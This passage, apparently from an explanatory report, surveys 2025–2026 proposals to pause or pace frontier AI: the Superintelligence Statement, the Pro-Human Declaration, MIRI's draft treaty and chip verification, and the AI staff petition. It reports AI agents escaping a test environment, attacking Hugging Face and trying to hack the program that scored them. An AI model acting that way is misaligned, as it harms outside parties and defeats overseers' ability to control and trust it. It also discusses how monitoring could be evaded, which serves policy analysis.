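The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months, and the same six areas of danger came up at each, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety. Governments have been slower. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that his government would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the call's deadline, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within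 a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres was asking countries for a framework to manage AI risks within another year.

### Thirty words on superintelligence

The operative text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is a single 30-word sentence. The conservative group Turning Point USA counted more than 29,000 signatures shortly after launch, and the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 by the end of the month. The end-of-October total was nearly double what the 2023 letter had collected in its first six weeks. A copy of the page from July 2026 lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

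The signatories call for a prohibition on the "development" of superintelligence, not just its release. A regulator would therefore need a proxy for capability, such as training compute, and the Statement doesn't name one. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute wrote "most" instead. A system better than anyone at mathematics, programming and persuasion but poor at many everyday judgments could fit the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

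The prohibition is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Both conditions are necessary, but the wording does not require anyone to lift the ban once they are met. The consensus must also come before the system exists, so it would have to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker models.

The Statement doesn't say who would judge whether either condition had been met, and each of the obvious candidates would centralise control in a different way. A UN panel that certified the consensus would act as a world authority. If Washington and Beijing decided, control would belong to a few governments. If the only qualified scientists worked for the leading companies, those companies would have great influence over the decision. Public buy-in is the more unusual condition because it gives ordinary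 people a veto over all three. The Statement doesn't specify which public must agree, or how to measure its support in a country without free polling.

Dean Ball, who signed the AI company staff's petition nine months later, criticised the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work and said one would be difficult to carry out. Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 gives this reply some support. However, MIRI had begun drafting its treaty before the Statement appeared, so some of the detailed work would have happened anyway.

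A more serious criticism is that the conditions might never be met. Scientists who cannot study a superintelligence may never agree that one is safe, and a few determined dissenters could deny that any consensus was broad. Governments could license one laboratory to experiment closer to the limit, but that laboratory would then have a monopoly on the most powerful AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures. He puts the burden of proof on developers, who say that the technology might cause human extinction. His answer is a good reason not to build an unsafe system, but it does not show that anyone could meet the conditions.

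The institute also denied wanting to slow AI down. It called for "controllable AI tools" aimed at particular problems in health, energy and education, which would keep many of the benefits. Nobody knows whether such tools could cure the same diseases as superintelligence, so it is unclear how much people would lose by forgoing it.

### The Pro-Human Declaration

The Statement's signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People with such different politics might agree on one sentence and nothing else, which would make them a poor coalition for writing a law. The Center for AI Safety saw the signatories' political range as a strength, because critics had long dismissed worries about superintelligence as fringe.

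The Future of Life Institute next tried to get its allies to agree on more. A coalition drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) at several workshops, completed it in New Orleans in January and released it on 4 March. It has 33 principles, one of which repeats the Statement's prohibition almost word for word. Others forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, and call for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

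The Declaration's backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Other backers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Moshe Vardi, who signed the 2023 letter despite disagreeing with nearly every line, also endorsed the Declaration. The coalition is less independent than it appears, because the Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter and the Statement, helped coordinate the Declaration and funds PauseAI, another endorser.

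One of the Declaration's five parts, on concentrated power, opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts for AI companies and any lasting loss of humanity's ability to change course. It says decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Elsewhere the Declaration opposes regulatory capture and says AI must not curtail free speech, religious practice or association. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre warning of power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

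This coalition opposes control by a few companies and by governments acting without consent, so critics who treat every supporter of a ban as an advocate of centralised control are wrong about it. It says nothing about a world authority, and its members would probably disagree about one. The endorsers include both a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the American proposal of 1946, and nationalists such as Bannon.

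The Declaration is much less clear about how to prevent both dangers at once. It calls for independent overseers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" highly autonomous systems, and for this oversight to exist before anyone builds such systems. The overseers would be very powerful, and the principles do not settle who would appoint or remove them. In the version the Future of Life Institute published, signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. Liability and competition rules are two of the main tools for limiting companies' power without giving a regulator control over every training run.

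The institute backed its message with an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million, starting in five states. The coalition continued to widen after the spring. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that on 20 October 2026 protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters joined a nationwide call for a freeze on rapid AI development. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

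## What it would take to enforce a halt

A halt to AI development needs someone to check that everyone is complying. Three plans from 2025 describe who that might be. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, many of them about how to build an "Off Switch" and use it for a "Halt". Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include the founder of PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on AI chips and on the people who make, buy and use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's draft treaty. Only the treaty sets specific limits for nearly everything, so it shows most clearly how much power a halt would create and who would hold it.

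### Finding the chips

The draft treaty measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total power, would have to declare them and keep them where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would send a list of all these chips to a new Coalition Technical Body and update it every 90 days.

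Some owners would hide their chips. The table shows how inspectors might find a hidden cluster and how soon it could reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations. The electricity figures count only the chips, at 700 watts each.

| H100s in the cluster | Electricity | Time to reach the cap | Deadline for finding it | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
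| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, watching the black market |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments for surrendered chips, watching the black market |

Each deadline falls close to when a cluster of the size it covers could finish a prohibited training run, so inspectors have almost no room for delay. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest.

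Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find 10,000 chips in one place. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors found 99% of the lower number, the remaining 1,000 chips could still reach the cap in 12 days once somebody put them together.

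New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose giving each chip a permanent identifier and recording every change of owner. Cloud companies would have to check their largest customers' identities and plans, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering.

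Records of chips and customers could expose a buyer who used a false name or a chip that turned up in the wrong country. They would miss a customer who gave a real name but lied about the purpose, and any chip bought before the records began. China's growing chip industry would also be a large gap unless China admitted inspectors.

### Checking the cap on training

The cap of 10²⁴ operations is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed for training. A developer could still train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Companies could keep running larger models they had already built, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

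Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. The developer would submit all its code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a university in Brazil would need both approvals for a fairly modest experiment.

Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from ordinary use. They could measure a data centre's electricity, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training normally moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

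Slow cables may not work for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite January 2025 research from Google DeepMind showing that large-scale training could run on about a hundredth of the bandwidth it had previously required.

The Compute Pause Button relies more on the chips themselves. A regulator would license each chip for a set number of operations, after which the chip would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. Manufacturers might be able to add this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, though a capable state could probably tamper with it. A sturdier version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that counted the chip's operations and attached a receipt to each result. Adding up the receipts behind a finished model would give its total training compute. This version needs several more years of research.

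A licence for one chip cannot limit a whole training run. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about a month to use up a licence for 10²¹ operations. A thousand chips with that licence could perform 10²⁴ operations, and the regulator could not tell from the licences whether the chips had served customers or trained a single model. But the regulator would still have great power over companies, because it could stop their chips by declining to renew the licences.

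### Limits on research

Because better methods would undermine the cap, the draft treaty restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Governments would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

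To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Wider checks would cover the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences and the million or so who work for the most important hardware companies.

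Interviews would probably expose a large secret project, because so many people would have to keep quiet about it, but they could easily miss three people testing a new idea on ordinary computers. Inspectors could also check the code of runs that needed permission. Those runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

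Even the paper proposing restrictions on research calls them "controversial and normally a bad idea". Its main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying a few hundred AI researchers to work on something else would be cheap compared with one large data centre, but it would not stop anyone who refused the money.

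### Surprise inspections and force

Under the draft treaty, any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. If the treaty's Executive Council approved, the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would still have satellites, spies and informants. Members would promise to protect informants from retaliation and offer them asylum.

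A country that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members. If it worked towards superintelligence, it could face sanctions and eventually what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Members that broke the rules would face the same treatment. Any member could take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, though it would have to try other measures first unless time was short. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

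The treaty makes force easier to justify by treating anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. On a strict reading, that includes somebody who trained a small model on 16 chips for eight days without reporting it. Force would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a strike over something so minor. But the Executive Council would review an attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. In 1946, Baruch wanted punishments that no country could veto. MIRI's approach makes it easier for the two strongest countries to sign, but it also weakens enforcement against them.

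### Who would hold the power

The draft treaty would give control to the United States and China. Its Executive Council could admit more members only if both agreed. The council would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body and could amend the treaty for every country, including those without a vote. The Coalition Technical Body could do little that either government opposed.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that either a national regulator or a treaty body could license chips, and that a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN could set export rules, but they do not choose among these options. A G7 council would leave control with a few governments, while a UN body with the same powers might become a world authority. Their plan would also let governments restrict electricity or internet access for people who broke the rules, but it includes no court that could restore access.

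Barnett and Scher do not settle who would hold the Off Switch, but they name the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possibilities. A short pause might begin in the United States alone, but a long moratorium would have to be global. They leave for later research how to prevent an illegitimate group from seizing the switch and how to weigh false alarms against the danger of acting too late.

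| | Compute Pause Button | Off Switch and Halt | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National regulators or an international body; not settled | The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states; not settled | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Who inspects | National regulators, an international body and certified private auditors | Not settled; perhaps a new agency like the one for atomic energy | The Coalition Technical Body, alongside American and Chinese inspectors |
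| What private persons must disclose | Identity and purpose when renting large amounts of computing power; location, ownership and use of advanced chips | Not settled; a preference for methods that protect privacy | Clusters of more than 16 H100s; code and data for runs above 10²² operations; for some researchers, their jobs and the nature of their work |
| How to appeal | No procedure | No procedure | States can complain to the Executive Council, and researchers can ask for changes to the research rules; no independent court |
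| How it ends | No stated condition | When people have justified confidence that AI development will not cause a catastrophe | No end date; the Executive Council must agree to end it |

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, but they did not write these into the treaty. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in force indefinitely by refusing to amend the treaty. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still be subject to Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond those of earlier treaties.

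### Lessons from weapons inspectors

Planners have long looked to weapons treaties for a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and its inspectors take samples that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. With help from member states' intelligence services, the agency exposed undeclared uranium enrichment in Iran in the early 2000s.

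Chemical weapons inspectors face a problem similar to the one AI inspectors would face, because the same plant and ingredients can make either a weapon or an ordinary product. They have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but they can search for physical traces. A training run leaves nothing on a chip that an inspector could swab, so AI inspectors would depend heavily on records made during the run.

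The chemical weapons treaty also gives inspectors a stronger right of entry. Any member can demand a surprise inspection in another member's territory, and the suspected country cannot veto it. But no member used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, which suggests that governments may hesitate to accuse each other formally even when the rules allow it.

A halt on AI would require the two leading countries to inspect each other, whereas nuclear inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left. They could not enter the factories, but AI inspectors would need much closer access to a data centre.

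The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet North Korea left and built a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining. The world has survived those failures. Scher and colleagues think it might not survive a single failure with superintelligence, so they propose much harsher penalties for countries that refuse.

### Safeguards against abuse

The paper proposing the draft treaty acknowledges that governments could misuse the treaty's powers. It argues that the current course is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people. That is a reason to consider a halt, but a halt would still need strong safeguards against such misuse.

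Shared vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but they do not protect third countries, or researchers in either of the two, from decisions both governments support. An independent court could hear complaints about those decisions without slowing inspections much, but none of the three plans includes one.

The draft limits what inspectors may do. They would see training code and data only under controlled access, and could not remove storage devices. A country would face at most 20 surprise inspections a year. However, the Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so a European company would have to trust both with its trade secrets. Military and intelligence data centres could have lighter checks with fewer foreign visitors. Armed forces might otherwise reject the treaty, but the lighter checks would make monitoring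 weakest where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

Expiry dates could also prevent abuse. In an emergency, the head of the Coalition Technical Body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The treaty as a whole has no expiry date. If it lapsed every five years unless both governments renewed it, neither could prolong it alone, but either could end it by refusing to renew, perhaps just when that government saw a chance to overtake the other.

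*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes another option, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that the factories were idle, without seeing what any chip was computing. According to the paper, this could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any controls on research or existing chips, but only if it began soon enough. The paper cites a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If that forecast is right, a halt that began in mid-2027 would leave ten times as much computing power in use as one that began in mid-2025.

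A government that had to enforce a halt tomorrow would depend on the more intrusive methods, and might end up watching people, because the alternatives are not ready. Barnett and colleagues rate espionage, site inspections and the tracking of key researchers as technically ready. They judge that chips able to report their own location or limit their own use lack even working prototypes.

### What would force wider monitoring

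The 16-chip limit works only while small clusters are harmless. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $32 million at 2025 prices, and no owner would have to declare any of them. Linked over the internet, the clusters could reach the cap in about 12 days, or 24 if slow connections halved their speed. The treaty forbids this, but no single site would look suspicious, because 16 chips use about as much electricity as 16 American homes. If such training became practical, inspectors would have to track individual chips or examine internet traffic between small sites.

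The computing power needed for a dangerous model could also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, two or three chips could do the work of 16. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers if that became necessary, and think it would be wrong to try.

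AI systems that can do research would require another kind of monitoring. The draft treaty concentrates on training and lets people keep using existing models, because in August 2025 its authors did not think those models could advance AI much by themselves. That is harder to believe now that Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code. A halt that began now would probably have to restrict what people ask models to do, which the authors say would take more invasive measures. AI companies already screen users' requests for attempts to make biological weapons, and could screen for forbidden AI research in the same way, except when people run open-weight models on chips the companies don't control.

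## AI company staff ask for the means to slow down, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for enforcing a halt. The least intrusive tools of this kind had not yet been built. The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is seven sentences long. According to The Decoder, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

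### Why the appeal came from inside

AI was already doing much of the signatories' work. In June Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it thought this overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI.

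Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its model averaged roughly a threefold speed-up. By April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still chose which problems to work on, but the models were getting much better at the work of building their successors.

Anthropic argued that one laboratory pausing alone would change who was in the lead but would not start the wider deliberation that was missing. On 4 June the company became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios.

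On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The petition appeared a week later. One signatory from OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, said recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than staff had thought. Another, Geoff Penington, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder to find.

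### What the seven sentences commit anyone to

The petition opens with the hope of a "dramatically better future" and the warning that this outcome "is not guaranteed", a phrase that covers anything from disappointing economic growth to extinction.

As their reason for acting, the signatories say that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. This is the most specific part of the petition. It warns about a process, recursive self-improvement, so the warning doesn't go out of date when a stronger model appears. The 2023 letter measured danger against GPT-4, which rivals soon overtook.

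The signatories write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", a statement that even someone who expects never to need a slowdown can agree with. The obstacle, they write, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

The request begins by mentioning "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which Mowshowitz reads as a pitch to the White House. The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing "automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also don't specify what the tools are, who could use them, or when. The tools could be anything from better reporting by companies to inspections of foreign data centres.

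| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Staff petition, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | All AI laboratories; governments if they did not | The US government |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| Timing | Immediately, for at least six months | No date |
| Standard of safety | Safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | None |
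| Who could sign | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |

The 2026 petition made a softer request than the 2023 letter and attracted people who had refused the earlier one. No leading company agreed to pause in 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. However, the softer request leaves no way to tell whether anyone has complied. Two months after the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute could report that it saw no hint of a pause. A company can support the 2026 petition and still train models as fast as it likes, and a government could claim to have granted the request by funding a conference.

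### Pacing, as the signatories understand it

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said of the many signatories he had spoken to, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference between pausing and pacing. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until somebody can switch the engine off.

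Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's", meaning that of July 2026. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at the same company, thinks governments may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. An indefinite ban would require far more powerful tools than Ball's slowdown, and the petition does not specify which to build.

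The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects that once companies fully automate AI research, an improvement that now takes three to six months could arrive at least every 24 hours. Pacing would then mean adding artificial gaps between models so that people had time to test each one. Hammond also fitted a straight line to the pace of recent releases, which implied a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases would make sense, and a straight line is little guide to how automated research would behave. But a government would need tools for pacing well before progress came close to that speed.

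Other signatories were wary of the tools themselves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form they should take and hoped the governance part would not become sprawling or excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### Who signed

At launch, 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz considered xAI, by then part of SpaceX, the only conspicuous absence.

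The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,273 on 30 July, when the list also included Microsoft staff, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). By 2 August it was 1,324, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own company, had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The total grew by about 17% in five days. The 2023 letter grew roughly 25-fold in its first five weeks, but anyone could sign it. The petition's organisers had probably reached most of the willing staff before they published it.

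Andrew Trask estimated on the evening of the launch what share of each company's staff had signed:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn misses employees without a profile and can include former employees who have not updated theirs. A company's headcount also includes sales staff and lawyers, who do not build models. If half of Anthropic's 5,567 people worked outside research and engineering and none of them had signed, nearly 20% of the rest would have signed. Google's figure is the least reliable, because Google employs far more than 10,219 people and it is unclear which of them LinkedIn counted as AI staff. Trask counted signatories by searching the petition's website for each company's name,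 which could also pick up mentions in comments.

Signing was also harder for some people than others. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive and with a position their employer had published in June. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed on the day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Zhao's signature is therefore better evidence of personal conviction than most signatures from Anthropic.

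### The companies' endorsements

Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI gave a more conditional endorsement, saying it expected that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

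Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, so it was partly an industry appeal to the government and only partly an employee protest. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought this weakened it, because employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring Altman back. Physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence on policy even though their profession had built the bomb. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack expertise, so credible public signals help them justify acting.

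Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signatories of bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to most of the employees, who cannot stop a training run, but it is a reasonable challenge to Amodei. OpenAI's decision to halt training after the attack on Hugging Face shows that a company can stop alone, at least briefly. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be making models more capable. In his view, the danger was now great enough to make stopping alone rational, and each company that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. Amodei's best answer is Anthropic's earlier argument that less cautious companies might catch up. Neither side can cite a case in which a frontier company stopped for months and its rivals had to respond.

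The Next Web reported two other objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. That is a strong argument against American companies slowing down alone, but the signatories had asked for an international effort for this reason. Other critics suspected large companies of using safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that four days before the petition, Nvidia had rallied companies behind a rival letter defending open-weight models.

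### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the petition existed but thought it played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He added that the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by saying the bridge could make commuting dramatically better.

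Soares also objected to the three stated purposes of the extra time. He suspected that signatories took "address emerging risks" to mean preventing machines from replacing humanity, while readers would take it to mean dealing with models that break into other companies. He thought that "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, and that no human security measure could contain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

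Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but defended the organisers' decision not to use it. He thought their wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and agreed with that choice, because people could support preparations without agreeing on how bad things might get or whether to act yet. In his view, the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

He is probably right about "stop", given how few companies supported the pause in 2023. The case for leaving out extinction is weaker, because company heads Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed a sentence about it in May 2023. Mentioning it might have deterred some of the employees who signed in 2026, but nobody has tested this.

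The petition's ambiguity also let others decide what the signatories had asked for. ABC7 Los Angeles, which carried CNN's report, opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Representative Ted Lieu linked the petition to a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Josh Gottheimer endorsed both the petition and mandatory rules. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their own scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded that they pause immediately. He quoted earlier promises by all three companies to stop if they could not control the danger. The petition drew support from all three politicians but proposed no measure they could vote on.

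### Who would hold the tools

Mowshowitz also reports that many people "cry 'international tyranny'" at any groundwork for collective action, though he names none of them. The charge overstates what the signatories requested, because the petition creates no authority and restricts nobody. But the signatories did ask governments to develop a power before anyone had agreed on its limits, and Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism".

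Any of the three forms of centralised control could follow. An international effort might lead to a world authority, although the petition is addressed to a single government. Ball suggests starting with the United States and China, which would leave the decisions to those two countries. According to Axios, Altman wants the government to control the tools and make the decisions so that both are managed democratically, but voters in other countries would have no say.

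Hammond suggests starting with a consortium of AI companies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives firms some protection from antitrust law when they make agreements the US government has approved. The consortium would pay for independent testing and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. His plan would leave much of the control with a few companies and put off the question of China until the companies had learned to cooperate at home.

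Some people thought this illiberal. Hammond replied that liberalism itself began when people deferred to a common power to avoid killing one another. He was alluding to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wanted that power to be nearly absolute, so the comparison does little to reassure anyone who fears tyranny. His better argument is that an uncontrolled acceleration could also concentrate power, in whichever company reached it first, so refusing to build any tools does not protect liberty either.

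Some tools would be much less dangerous to build than others. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI proposed starting with public information about frontier training, the models that companies use internally, and the pace of progress. Mowshowitz favoured two ideas from the AI Futures Project: requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, and requiring a detailed argument that a system is safe. A national regulator could apply both without monitoring the public, though neither would slow a developer in another country.

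### Washington's answer

The White House does not appear to have replied to the petition directly. Altman said he had already discussed the need for pacing with officials there. The administration had restricted some frontier models case by case over the previous two months, and had argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China.

The administration continued the monitoring that the signatories had mentioned. In early August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new federal process for advanced AI, many details of which were confidential. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Voters and foreign governments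 could not judge a process they had not seen, so it did little for the public oversight that Wolfe wanted.

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The announcement came two months after the petition, but nothing in it shows that the petition prompted it. A domestic accord would not bind China, and President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" at the UN that month left little room for the international effort the signatories had requested.

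## Company heads endorse a slowdown, and the fear of a cartel, autumn 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies had backed a slowdown before the White House announced its accord. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement. In effect, they accused the companies of forming a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to produce less or charge more.

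### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies in July. He called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". Some had sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the agents had also tried to hack the program that scored them. Other companies, including Anthropic, had seen similar but less severe incidents, so he wanted every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the July attack.

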